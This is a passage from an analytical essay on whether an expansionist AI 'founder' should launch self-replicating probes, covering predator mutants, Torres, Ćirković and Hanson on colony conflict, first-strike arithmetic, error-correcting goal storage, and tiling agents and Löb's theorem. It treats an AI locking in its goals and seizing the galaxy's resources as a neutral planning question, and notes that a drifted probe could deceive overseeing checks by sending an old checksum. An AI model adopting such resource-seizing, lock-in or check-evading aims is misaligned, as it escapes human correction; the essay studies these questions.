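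Even so, a predator may still pursue the founder's goals. The mutation changes which machines it treats as raw material, but its mission could be encoded in a separate part of its description, like von Neumann's device F, and survive intact. If the founder wants paperclips and the predators still make them, the founder gets its paperclips despite losing its original probes. The loss would matter much more to an AI that values its own survival or that of its copies.

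Each replacement makes the mission less likely to survive. If each new predator had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the mission, it would have less than a half chance of lasting through seven replacements. Selection would tend to lower that chance further by favouring predators that copied themselves faster because they had dropped the mission.

How much this matters depends on when the founder gets what it wants. An AI that wants each star surveyed once could have most of its results in the first few million years, while the original probes were still ahead of the predators. It would then have secured most of the value V in the earlier launch test by the time the lineage changed. But those early years give little to an AI that wants to use the stars for billions of years, and for that AI q, the chance that a lineage keeps its founder's goals, might fall close to zero.

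Predators could also raise L, the harm that a drifted lineage does. A lineage with an eccentric mission might leave the founder alone, but a probe that dismantles its relatives for parts has no obvious reason to spare the founder, whose home system would contain the richest supply of finished parts. A founder that never sent out probes would not face this threat. Predation is a better reason for restraint than a fear of vague changes in outlook, because it gives the descendants something to gain from coming back.

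The founder might still send out probes, because it could strengthen its error correction, defend its home system, or limit the number of generations, which Ellery also recommends.

### Probes that can defend themselves

All these models assume that probes meet at random, as the fish do in Volterra's model, and that prey never detect predators. Wiley questioned the assumption that prey would be defenceless, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that builders might foresee hostile probes and equip their own to evade enemies, fight them, or make contact and cooperate. They also noted that probes from different civilisations would treat one another as raw material, so a predator need not be a mutant.

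Being harder to eat would protect the originals only briefly. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a defence that halves β doubles the number of predators the originals can withstand, from 1.98 to 3.96. But predators living on rock double their numbers in about 0.9 units of time, so the defence gives the originals roughly that much extra time.

The result could reverse if the originals fought back. Chen and colleagues defined the predator as whichever side gains from an encounter, so their mutants win by definition. But a new mutant starts out alone among many originals. Suppose originals destroy mutants at a rate of 0.11xy, slightly faster than the 0.1xy at which mutants profit from eating originals. A lone mutant then gains 0.75 from mining and loses 0.01 for every original nearby. Wherever there are more than 75 originals, its line tends to shrink, so the first predator probably never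 multiplies into a population.

This defence works best where probes are crowded, so it would protect an established system better than a frontier star with a single probe. It also requires that every probe can recognise mutants and will attack them. A probe with faulty recognition might mistake its healthy relatives for mutants and prey on them, since it would already be armed and programmed to attack mutants.

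Cooperation is harder to model mathematically than predation, but intelligent probes might prefer it. An original and a mutant that share an asteroid belt have enough rock for far more copies than either could build in a million years. Fighting over each other's parts would risk destroying both to gain a few thousand tons of refined material. Predation may be rare between probes that can talk and keep agreements, even if their goals are quite different, but probes too simple to bargain would not have that option.

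## Torres, Ćirković and Hanson on rivalry between distant colonies

A predator probe attacks its relatives because part of its design has failed. Intelligent descendants could drift just as far from their founder's goals and still choose how to treat one another. They might trade, fight or keep to their own stars, so the danger of fragmentation depends on whether descendants with different goals would have reason to fight.

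The philosopher Torres gave a bleak answer in a 2018 paper in the journal Futures and summarised it that year in the science magazine Nautilus.

### Torres's argument that distance leads to war

Torres considered human settlers and assumed that no aliens would interfere with them. Settlers on different planets would evolve apart under natural selection, and much faster once they began to rebuild their own bodies and brains. Their emotions, mental abilities and lifespans could come to differ. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too, until one species could no longer understand another's motives and might even doubt that the other was conscious, and so have little moral reason to spare it.

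Colonies that are strangers to one another would not trust each other, so each would prepare to defend itself. Its neighbours could not be sure that the preparations were only defensive, and would arm themselves in response. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

Among people, the usual remedy is a government strong enough to punish attackers, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres argued that no Leviathan could police distant colonies. Gliese 581, for example, is about 20 light-years away, so a call for help from there would take about 20 years to reach Earth. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would then need another 82 years to get there.

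The remaining option is deterrence, in which each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Torres expected this to fail too. Among billions of species, a victim might not know which one had attacked it, and a powerful enough weapon might leave no survivors to retaliate. A species that fears a future attack then has a reason to strike first, even if it bears its neighbours no ill will. Torres concluded that humanity should delay colonising space for as long as possible.

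The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), pointed out that the argument may show only that war is possible, not that it is likely. Hobbes thought that people fight over scarce resources, out of fear, and for reputation. Danaher expected isolation to reduce conflict, because colonies 200 light-years apart would share no resources and have little reason to care what the others were doing.

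### Ćirković's reply

Milan Ćirković, the astronomer who had earlier written with Bradbury, answered Torres in the same journal with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He said Torres was inconsistent in applying a theory about biological humans to beings that would no longer be biological. He argued that aggression, territoriality and loyalty to kin come from natural selection, and that postbiological minds would lose them. Uploaded minds in a virtual city could copy themselves easily and would have no genes to pass on or predators to fear.

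This is a reasonable answer to the argument about tribal hatred, but fear and competition can arise without evolution. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and protect itself. Ćirković accepted that divergent goals can cause conflict, but thought Torres had to show that they would be a major cause of war.

Later in the paper he also reintroduced natural selection, in this case among machines. He argued that an AI built to make spaceships would easily defeat one built to make paperclips, and would be more likely to fill the universe with its values.

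Ćirković is more persuasive on the logistics of war. An invader has to bring everything across light-years, while the defenders have their whole industry around them. Defenders who are losing can also destroy whatever the invader came for. No one needs to fight for raw material while some stars are unclaimed, and if colonists had settled 99 per cent of 100 billion stars, a billion would still be free. Torres also mentioned weapons that could destroy galaxies. Ćirković calculated that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy. It would also take tens of millions of years, which would give the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

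He accepted that zealots might fight to spread an ideology, but expected them to use radio messages or self-copying software instead of warships, and expected defences against these to improve. This is less reassuring for a founder that wants its colonies to keep its goals, because it can lose a colony to a persuasive message as surely as to an invasion.

Ćirković's most serious charge was that Torres's argument would also justify repression on Earth. If diversity leads to war, it should also do so on Earth, because people will be able to redesign their minds without leaving the planet. War would also be more practical there than between stars, because people would be closer together. By Torres's reasoning, someone ought to suppress diversity on Earth, by force if necessary. Ćirković found this repugnant, and thought that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity.

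Torres can reply that the argument depends on distance as well as diversity. A government on Earth can keep the peace among people who disagree without making them alike. The charge of repression is stronger against Torres's conclusion that colonisation should be delayed, because a delay of centuries would require some authority to stop every group that wanted to leave.

Waiting is also risky if Torres is wrong about aliens. Ćirković noted that aliens could colonize the stars while humanity stayed at home, and if Torres were right about future weapons, Earth would be an easy target.

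### Hanson's model of a moving frontier

Colonies can also compete without ever fighting. In his 1998 paper on burning the cosmic commons, Hanson used economics to work out who would end up at the front of a long expansion. He made four main assumptions:

- Colonists' values vary or can change, and each colony makes its own decisions.
- Nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to land gets it.
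- Technology has stopped improving.
- The expansion has lasted long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the frontier behave.

Each colony grows at its star and then launches "seeds", Hanson's term for whatever starts a new colony. The average number that survive the trip to the next star is

G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has built up by the time it launches. C is the amount needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive. R rises the longer the colony waits, and A rises with the distance the seeds fly.

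Suppose G, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to found new colonies, is above 1 at the frontier. Colonists there have more surviving seeds than they need to keep their line going. Some could trade the surplus for speed by launching sooner or flying farther between stops, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can continue until G falls to 1, and Hanson's main result is that G equals 1 at a stable frontier.

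Suppose that a colony can launch 1,024 seeds after 100 years, that the seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light, and that half of those still flying fail every 5 light-years. Three lineages use these seeds differently. One lineage, the builders, spends an extra 100 years at each star on a project its founder cared about.

| Lineage | Years at each star | Light-years per trip | Surviving seeds per colony | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
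|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 25 | 32 | 7.1% |
| Racers | 100 | 50 | 1 | 8.3% |
| Builders | 200 | 50 | 1 | 7.1% |

After 120,000 years, the racers have covered 10,000 light-years, and the other two lineages are about 1,400 light-years behind. The builders' founder may have wanted the stars only for its project, but the colonists now at the frontier are the ones who skip that project.

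A colony can sometimes do better in the race by staying at a star longer, because launching too early leaves it with too few seeds. Hanson found that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, frontier colonists should wait to launch until their growth begins to slow. They should also devote a great deal of their resources to making seeds sturdier, since a million seeds that are twice as hard to destroy are worth as much to them as a trillion ordinary ones.

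An AI could avoid much of this selection. If its probes copied themselves accurately enough, no faster-spreading variants would arise for selection to favour. It could also reduce the number of generations by sending probes from each site to more destinations. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* describes a long chain of colonies, but *Eternity in six hours* assumes that each site sends out far more probes than usual, which allows a much shorter chain.

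The AI could also tell its descendants to race first and start on its project after the frontier has moved on. The instruction should slow them very little. Even if it made them 0.1 per cent slower than the racers in the table, they would be only 600 years, or one generation, behind after 50,000 light-years. The galaxy is too small for this delay to matter much. It would be harder to make sure that the descendants still obey the instruction when the race is over.

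### What the frontier would leave behind

Hanson's 1998 paper is unusual in suggesting how fragmentation could make colonization hard to detect. He compared the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would use whatever supported rapid growth and then hurry after the leaders, rather than stay to capture starlight or dismantle stars, because the benefits would come too slowly. Hanson cited a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars that found surrounding matter blocks less than 1 per cent of each star's light. The solar system could be a rare untouched spot in a region that colonists crossed long ago.

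Astronomers could test the model. If it is correct, they should find a wall of colonising activity at some distance from Earth and a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth. They might also find abandoned mines, launchers and wrecked seeds nearby.

But the quiet depends on almost nobody staying behind, and Hanson later doubted that this would last. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he explained that a lineage could leave a few settlers at its stars and still compete at the frontier. Those settlers would eventually fill the region. If they stayed at only one star in a million, and stars were 5 light-years apart, the occupied stars would be about 500 light-years apart. Settlers spreading at 7 per cent of the speed of light could fill the gaps in less than 10,000 years. Hanson had also acknowledged in the 1998 paper that slower colonists might follow the first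 wave and use what it had left. A wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much space in the same time.

Hanson's model explains an empty sky only if every lineage abandons the stars behind it. This condition is almost as demanding as the universal restraint that Sagan and Newman needed, and selection against staying behind is weak, as Hanson observed. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his 2008 assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants, so he did not present the model as a confident forecast.

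### When different goals lead to conflict

Very different goals can be less dangerous than similar ones. An AI that wants to study untouched planets could share a star system with one that wants to turn asteroids into computers. But two AIs that want to turn all matter into paperclips of slightly different shapes would compete for every atom.

However, a lineage has less to gain from war when its rival's goals differ only slightly from its own. If the rival already serves 90 per cent of the lineage's goals, capturing one of its stars gains the lineage only a tenth of what it would gain by capturing a star from a rival that serves none of them. If capturing a star uses up resources worth half a star, war is worthwhile only against a rival that serves less than half of the lineage's goals.

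Some goals would give a colony reason to attack stars it had no use for. Torres imagined a colony that wanted to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer. Its neighbours could not make peace with it by offering territory.

Fear could lead to war even if neither side wanted the other's stars. Suppose two colonies have the same weapons. A colony that waits is destroyed only if its neighbour attacks and the attack succeeds. A colony that strikes first is destroyed only if its strike fails and the neighbour's retaliation succeeds. The neighbour's attack is equally likely to succeed in either case, so striking first is safer only if the neighbour is more likely to attack than the first strike is to fail.

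If nine strikes in ten succeed, a colony should strike first when it puts the chance of being attacked above 10 per cent. Its neighbour can make the same calculation, so each has good reason to fear the other. If only one strike in ten succeeds, a colony should wait unless it puts that chance above 90 per cent. Torres is concerned that attackers could be anonymous, which would lower the threshold. If victims could identify and punish the attacker only one time in five, it would fall from 90 per cent to 18 per cent.

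### Attack and defence across light-years

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) examined how likely such attacks are to succeed in a war between two galaxies whose civilisations have reached the limits of technology. Wiblin presented the analysis for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, with an example of two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart and three kinds of weapon.

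A laser beam would arrive without warning, and if a civilisation could combine the output of a whole galaxy into one beam of 10^35 watts, it could blow apart a planet like Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker could hit a star, because its path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.

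Projectiles travelling near the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. But if they travel at 90 per cent of light speed, a defender that sees the launch has more than 250,000 years of warning, and a slight push from a laser is enough to make them miss. Invasion fleets are even less effective, because they have to slow down on arrival and their exhaust reveals them.

A civilisation spread across billions of moving habitats would be very hard to destroy. Millidge compared attacking one to "trying to punch holes in a fog". An attacker would do better to slip a few self-replicating probes into the enemy's galaxy and let them build up in secret, so the defender would also have to find and destroy them.

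Neighbouring colonies within one galaxy are much closer together, which helps the attacker. From 10 light-years away, a projectile at 90 per cent of light speed gives about 13 months of warning, and one at 99 per cent gives about five weeks. The essayist Gwern argues that a solar system would not see vessels this fast until it was too late. Lasers would still struggle against moving targets, because light from the target takes 10 years to reach the attacker and the beam takes another 10 to come back. In that time, a habitat drifting off its expected path at 1 kilometre a second would move more than 600 million kilometres from it. But planets cannot dodge, so a young colony with one inhabited planet would be in real danger.

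Torres's argument therefore fits nearby colonies best, but those are also the easiest to govern. Ćirković pointed out that the delays between nearby stars, of years or decades, are comparable to those in ancient empires. Some of the effects Torres described would require much longer delays, and attacks are hardest over the distances that would cause them.

### Bargaining between lineages

If neither side can easily conquer the other, both have reason to make a deal. Wiblin suggested that even an attacker with an ideological aim, such as stopping a practice it hates, could often get what it wants more easily by trading.

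How much a lineage prefers a deal depends partly on how it values more stars. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* includes models of how cooperation and fairness evolve when each further gain is worth less than the last. For example, if two lineages both want the same 100 stars and each values its holdings at the square root of their number, an even split gives each a value of about 7.1. A war for all 100 that either is equally likely to win gives each an average of 5, before counting any damage. An AI that values every star equally would be indifferent between the split and the war if fighting caused no losses, so even small losses from fighting should make it prefer the split.

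A distant lineage might still break its promise, and no court could punish it. An agreement to respect existing borders would be the easiest to keep, because strong defences would make it hard to break. Hanson similarly expected in 2008 that an invasion would use more resources than it gained, though he thought attackers might have enough resources for weapons that could destroy a colony from a distance.

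Unclaimed stars are harder to divide, since a lineage that agrees to hold back may lose them to one that made no such agreement. Hanson suggested that colonists travelling along the same path might still cooperate by excluding outsiders and agreeing not to aim for the same star. Groups that did this well would gradually take over more of the frontier. Selection can therefore favour groups that cooperate internally but still race everyone else.

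### Whether a founder should launch

Torres's argument implies a high value for L, the term in the earlier launch test for the harm done by drifted lineages, so a founder that accepts the argument should wait. But it would not explain an empty sky, because wars between colonies can happen only after an expansion, and an outside observer should see the survivors or the wreckage. Torres did mention one possible exception, a weapon that would destroy the universe at the speed of light, which no observer could see before it arrived.

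If Ćirković and Millidge are right about defence, L is small for a founder that spreads out its own infrastructure before launching probes. Such a founder can expand even if it expects its colonies to drift. Wiblin expected a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. An observer could easily notice a patchwork of lineages that used most of their stars' energy.

L is also small in Hanson's model, because frontier colonists have no reason to turn back. But q, the chance that they keep the founder's goals, could be close to zero after enough generations. The founder would get most of what it wanted from nearby stars and from any settlers that stayed behind and kept its goals. Launching would still usually be better than leaving those stars empty.

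Hanson's model gives a founder one reason to wait. In most of the cases he worked out, the first colonists should not leave until growth at home has slowed. Until then, a richer and more advanced home world could also overtake and overrun any colonists who left without permission. Once growth slows, the home world gradually loses that power, which is one reason Hanson later considered banning all colonies.

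## Designs for keeping goals unchanged over billions of years

Hanson's racers can take over the frontier only if some colonies abandon their founder's goals. An AI that could prevent this would have little to fear from its descendants, however far they spread. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the strongest case that an AI could. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can, would make it possible to perfectly preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values. AGI would also make it possible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

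### How an institution could keep its founder's values

Human institutions drift partly because their founders die. Later officials have to guess what a founder meant, and their own values affect the guess. An AGI-based institution could avoid this by storing both a written statement of the founder's values and a whole mind that understands them. Written rules always leave gaps, so whenever a hard case arose, the institution could start up the stored mind and ask it what to do.

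The institution preserves the stored mind by keeping copies in many places, comparing them, and repairing any that have changed, so neither slow decay nor a local disaster can destroy the original. The AIs that do the daily work are harder to keep constant because they learn. The institution can have several of them judge an important question separately and investigate any that disagrees with the others. It can also regularly reset them to a reference version, which reads its predecessor's records but does not inherit its changes in outlook.

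The remaining threats are a catastrophe that destroys every copy at once and an intelligent opponent that defeats the institution or tampers with it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore had in mind an institution strong enough to defend itself, but they did not rule out interference by aliens.

Their main subject was an institution on the scale of a world government. A lineage of probes would be harder to wipe out than an institution on one planet, because no ordinary catastrophe could reach a hundred stars at once. But the institution can compare its copies in a fraction of a second and replace a faulty one the same day. A probe has to do its own checking, and at Tipler's speeds the nearest probe that could step in is a century's flight away. Storage also preserves any mistakes the founder started with.

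### Majority votes among stored copies

Suppose, for illustration, that a probe's description, including its goals, takes up a trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing during a generation. Without redundant copies of the description, the probe would pass on about a million changed bits each time it reproduced.

A probe could carry five copies of its goals. Before building a child, it compares the copies bit by bit, takes the majority value for each bit, and rewrites all five to match. A bit comes out wrong only if at least three of its five copies have changed. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so if p is the chance that one copy of a bit changes, the chance of a wrong vote is about 10p³. With seven copies, four must change, and the chance is about 35p⁴. With nine, five must change, and the chance is about 126p⁵. An error that wins the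 vote is permanent, because the probe writes it into every copy.

| Copies | A given bit is wrong after the vote | Any of the trillion bits is wrong | Any change in one line of 20,000 generations | Expected number of changes in 100 billion replications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 1 million |
| 7 | 1 in 3 × 10^22 | 1 in 29 billion | 1 in 1.4 million | 3.5 |
| 9 | 1 in 8 × 10^27 | 1 in 8 × 10^15 | 1 in 400 billion | 0.00001 |

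Five copies would give a single line of probes good odds of crossing the galaxy unaltered, but about a million alterations would still occur across the galaxy. Nine copies would give good odds of no alterations anywhere. For an even chance that no predator probe ever arises, the risk of producing one must be no more than 1 in 140 billion at each copying. Seven copies would meet that limit if fewer than one in five alterations could produce a predator, and surely far fewer could.

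Checking more often also helps. If a probe held a vote every year of a 200-year generation, instead of once at the end, each copy would have less time to accumulate changes between votes. With five copies, that would cut the risk per generation by a factor of 40,000.

The starting figure of one in a million has some support. Ellery and Eiben's *To evolve or not to evolve* gives it as a typical error rate per bit for spacecraft communications, and says space systems routinely achieve one in a billion. Those rates are for sending data, not for storing it over centuries. For their lunar machines, Ellery and Eiben wanted one in 10^15, assuming there would never be more than a million of them. That rate is too high for probes spreading through a galaxy, because a trillion-bit description would pick up about 20 changes over 20,000 generations of copying.

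Keeping whole copies is also a highly inefficient use of memory, according to Ellery and Eiben, who prefer to nest one error-correcting code inside another, as spacecraft already do. In the standard they describe, one code adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 errors in each block. The other doubles the length of the result, bringing the total to about 2.3 times the original data, less than half the space needed for five copies. Adding more layers reduces the error rate exponentially, while the resources needed grow only linearly.

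A 64-bit checksum adds protection and takes up almost no storage. A random change to the description has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of leaving the checksum the same. A probe with five copies would get the vote wrong once in 100,000 generations, and the checksum would almost certainly reveal the mistake. The probe could often repair it too, because only about ten bits would split the vote three to two in a typical generation, and the probe could try the alternatives for those bits until the checksum matched. Over 100 billion replications, the chance that even one wrong description slipped through would be about 1 in 18 trillion.

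The number of copies a probe can carry depends on the kind of memory it can build. *Eternity in six hours* notes that DNA holds about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, so nine copies of a trillion bits would weigh 10 billionths of a gram. Ellery proposed a much bulkier memory for his lunar machine, made of wires threaded through small magnetic rings, because the machine could make it from local materials and radiation would rarely corrupt it. The densest version stores 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so a single copy of the trillion-bit description would fill 400,000 cubic metres, and nine would take up more space than the Great Pyramid. A simpler machine would need a much shorter description. Still, the low resource requirements for redundancy in the table assume that a probe can make compact memory out of asteroid rock, and Marinko's doubts about semiconductors apply here.

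### Faults that every copy shares

These figures assume that errors strike each copy independently, but a single fault can affect many copies at once. Ellery describes a copying head that scans the parent's memory and writes the child's. If one head writes all nine copies and misreads a bit, all nine will contain the same error. A bug in the program that counts the votes would also undermine the protection that multiple copies provide.

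Suppose each generation has a one in a million chance of a fault that changes every copy of a probe's goals. A line of 20,000 generations then has a 2 per cent chance of drifting, and 100 billion replications produce about 100,000 drifted probes, whether each probe carries nine copies or 900. Past a certain point, a builder should make the copies different instead of adding more, and use separate devices of different designs to write and read them.

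Probes could also check one another by comparing checksums. A checksum is short enough to radio to a neighbour 5 light-years away and get a reply within about ten years. The comparison would catch a fault that arose at only one star, but not a probe that had changed its goals and wanted to hide it, since that probe could send the old checksum.

Votes among minds have the same weakness. If five copies of an AI consider a question separately, comparing their answers will expose a copy whose hardware has failed. But if all five see the same misleading evidence, or the same clever argument for a bad conclusion, they will probably all fall for it. Minds of different designs would be less likely to share a blind spot, but they would also disagree more often even when none is faulty. The founder would also have to decide which of them to treat as the reference.

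In 2019, Ellery and Eiben thought some divergence was inevitable in a growing population, and one interpretation they offered was that error correction slows evolution without halting it. Ellery was more confident in his 2025 paper, where he wrote that layers of error correction, together with a limit on the number of generations, can prevent the mutations that make lineages diverge. The table supports the 2025 view for random errors and the 2019 view for shared faults. Neither paper's error-correcting codes would stop the decay of tools that Kowald described.

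### Few generations or many

The 20,000 generations come from the assumption that probes travel 5 light-years at a time. Making enough probes takes far fewer. Repeated doubling passes 100 billion after 37 rounds. If every probe builds two others and carries on working, the population triples each round, and Ellery reckons that 24 generations yield 424 billion machines. (That figure adds together the populations of all 24 rounds. The last round alone has 282 billion, still more than one per star.)

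How far probes can spread in 37 hops depends on the length of each hop. With hops of 5 light-years, no probe gets more than 185 light-years from home. To cross 100,000 light-years in 37 hops, probes would have to travel about 2,700 light-years per hop.

*Eternity in six hours* explains why a founder might choose even longer flights. A probe that is already up to speed needs no more fuel to coast to a distant target than to a near one, though the trip takes longer. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore have the founder launch probes straight at other galaxies instead of sending them in short hops with a stop for supplies after each. They point out that people imagine space travel as a series of such hops because explorers travelled that way on Earth.

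"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes that machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so a probe has to carry only the fuel it needs to stop. With fusion rockets for braking and replicators weighing 30 grams, the founding civilization could send two probes at 80 per cent of the speed of light to each of 762 million galaxies. The launches would use six hours of the Sun's output, or 11,400 years of it if each replicator weighed 500 tons, a deliberately pessimistic figure. Each arriving replicator builds its own collectors and launches probes at the stars around it, so two or three generations are enough to settle nearly every star within reach.

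The founder could settle its own galaxy in the same way. The number of generations determines what share of the stars end up with altered probes, while the total number of copyings determines whether there are any altered probes at all. With five stored copies, the chance that a line arrives altered is 18 per cent after 20,000 generations but only 3 in 100,000 after three. Across 100 billion stars, that smaller chance still leaves 3 million with altered probes. A founder that mainly wants most of the galaxy to serve its goals can ignore them, but one that fears even a single predator needs more stored copies or a checksum as well.

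Direct launches also have the advantage of concentrating most of the copying at a few sites. An error at a site that launches a billion probes is very serious, but the founder can run elaborate checks there that it could never run at 100 billion separate stars.

Long flights increase the risk of copying errors because stored bits can change on the way. At Tipler's speed of one-twentieth of the speed of light, a probe would take 2 million years to cross the galaxy, or 10,000 times the length of his probe generation. If bits change at the same rate in flight and the probe stays dormant throughout, 1 per cent of the bits in each copy will have changed by the time it arrives. Even a majority vote among nine copies would then leave about 12,000 bits wrong. At half the speed of light, the flight would take 200,000 years, and the chance of any error remaining after the vote would be about 12 per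 cent. A probe that woke every few centuries to correct its copies by majority vote would avoid nearly all of these errors, but it would need a computer and a power supply that still worked after hundreds of thousands of years in space.

A founder might also want to fix the number of generations in advance. Ellery suggests attaching a row of blank memory cells to the description. The parent physically removes one cell before each round of copying and gives its child a row of the same reduced length, so the line ends when the cells run out. This is simple if each parent builds one child per round, but a parent that builds two needs a second counter to give both children rows of equal length. Ellery warns that a fault in that counter could let the machines multiply without limit, as cancer cells do.

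Copying continues after the galaxy is full. If 100 billion colonies each rebuild their hardware every 1,000 years, that makes 10^17 rebuilds in a billion years. If a rebuild carries the same risk as a replication, about a dozen changes would get through across the galaxy in that time with nine copies. Using eleven copies would reduce the chance of even one change to about 1 in 20,000.

### The same goal applied differently

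In the earlier illustration, expansion into empty space was worthwhile if the chance of drift was below about 9 per cent. The chance of drift from random copying errors can be far lower than that. A founder that still stays at home for fear of drift must be worried about something else, probably that an exact copy of a goal can lead to different behaviour.

Suppose the founder wants its probes to use dead matter and leave living things alone. Two probes with identical descriptions of this goal each find a moon where chemical patterns in the ice grow and divide but do not seem to evolve. One decides the patterns are alive and leaves, while the other decides they are not and mines the moon. If each records its decision as a precedent for its copies, the next borderline case will probably push the two lineages further apart. A vote among stored copies of the goal would not detect an error in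 either lineage, because the stored goal has not changed.

Resets reduce the influence of precedent, because a reference mind that has never seen the earlier decisions would judge the next moon afresh. But it knows about the moon only what the working probe chooses to report. Frequent resets are also a problem because a mind restored to its state at launch, a million years ago, must either relearn everything or trust an archive that its drifted predecessors wrote.

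Neural networks trained by reinforcement, as Yudkowsky recognised, do not cleanly separate goals from knowledge, so training that adds knowledge can also change goals. Researchers have begun to measure such changes in language models. Keeping goals fixed would be easier if they were stored separately, because the founder could then lock them and let the rest of the AI learn freely. The founder can still preserve a network perfectly by storing all of it, but the stored version must not learn, while the copies that do the work have to, so their goals can still change.

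Another option is to send probes that never learn. Ellery and Eiben propose this for machines on the Moon, whose neural networks would have fixed connections trained in advance. But they acknowledge that no two manufactured circuits are exactly alike, so each machine needs some adjustment after it is built, and a machine that can adjust its connections can learn. They consider allowing limited learning but doubt that anyone could enforce the limits, and they think partial control is worse than none because it gives "an illusion of control where there is none".

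A ban on learning is easier to imagine for some missions than others. A probe that only mines asteroids and builds more probes might manage with fixed behaviour, because rocks are much the same everywhere. A probe that has to recognise alien life, bargain with another civilisation or fight a predator would meet situations its designers never thought of.

Sending probes directly to their targets would reduce the number of generations from 20,000 to three, which would limit goal drift if probes reinterpreted their goals mostly when setting up at a new star. But colonies would keep meeting new situations for billions of years after they arrived. If each colony had a 1 in 100,000 chance per millennium of a lasting change in how it understood its goal, nearly all of them would have changed after a billion years, regardless of the number of generations.

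### Whether an AI can trust its successors

The probes discussed so far copy an existing design. An AI that lasts for billions of years will probably also want to improve its design, and it then has to judge whether a successor it has not fully tested, and which may be cleverer than it is, will still serve its goals. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes an agent as tiling itself when it builds similar or slightly better versions of itself that do the same in turn, like a pattern that repeats across a floor.

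Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) formulated the problem mathematically in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. In the post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky explained that testing would not be enough because it leaves some chance of failure at each step, and if those chances are independent, the risk accumulates. An AI that was 99.99 per cent sure of each successor would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one failure in 20,000 steps. A mathematical proof avoids this accumulation because, if its axioms are true, it is equally reliable at every step.

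Researchers have considered an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action serves its goal. To build a successor that follows the same rule, the agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true, because it cannot know the successor's future actions and check each one. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the agent needs this guarantee about its own reasoning too, which is limited by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts the result, a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement. An agent that trusted itself about every statement could therefore prove all of them, including false ones, so a sound agent can trust itself only about statements it has already proved.

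*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that may act once it has proved a certain sentence. The machine proves that a proof of the sentence exists. Most people would say that it should then act, but it cannot infer that the sentence is true from the fact that it is provable. Adding a rule that allows this inference does not help, because the same problem arises for the enlarged system.

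One way round the obstacle is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms than its parent, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. The axioms can be weakened only a limited number of times, which would be a problem for an AI that rewrites itself every day but might not be for a founder of probes. If the founder knows how many generations its expansion needs, whether three or 20,000, it can start with that many levels and a few to spare. The last probe in the line could not approve a successor, so the chain of axioms would also limit the number of generations, rather like Ellery's row of blank cells.

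Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a pattern that could repeat forever. They found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but said that these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. Their main results applied to agents that reason with certainty. They had only a very crude version for agents that weigh probabilities, as any probe would have to, and left the general problem open.

Later work has mostly tried to change how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself, and proposed two that remain consistent. Another approach drops the requirement of proof. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the plan to dismantle Mercury, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport used this in *Understanding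 Trust* (2025) to sketch basic tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes they expect.

Demski and colleagues studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have committed to before it knew its situation. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a policy that specifies an action for every possible situation. They proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. The proof is short, and they did not find it satisfying. No founder could list in advance what every probe should do at every star. If it could, its successors would have nothing left to decide, so the founder would not need to consider whether to trust them.

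In the other version, the agent makes each decision as it comes, which is more realistic but creates a coordination problem. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent has to choose twice between a green and a red button and does not remember its first choice. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects that it pressed red the first time, it will press red again and settle for the lower prize. Two probes at different stars could get stuck in the same way, even with identical goals. The theorem for this version has to assume that the agent never gets stuck like this, which Demski and colleagues called a bold and unjustifiable assumption.

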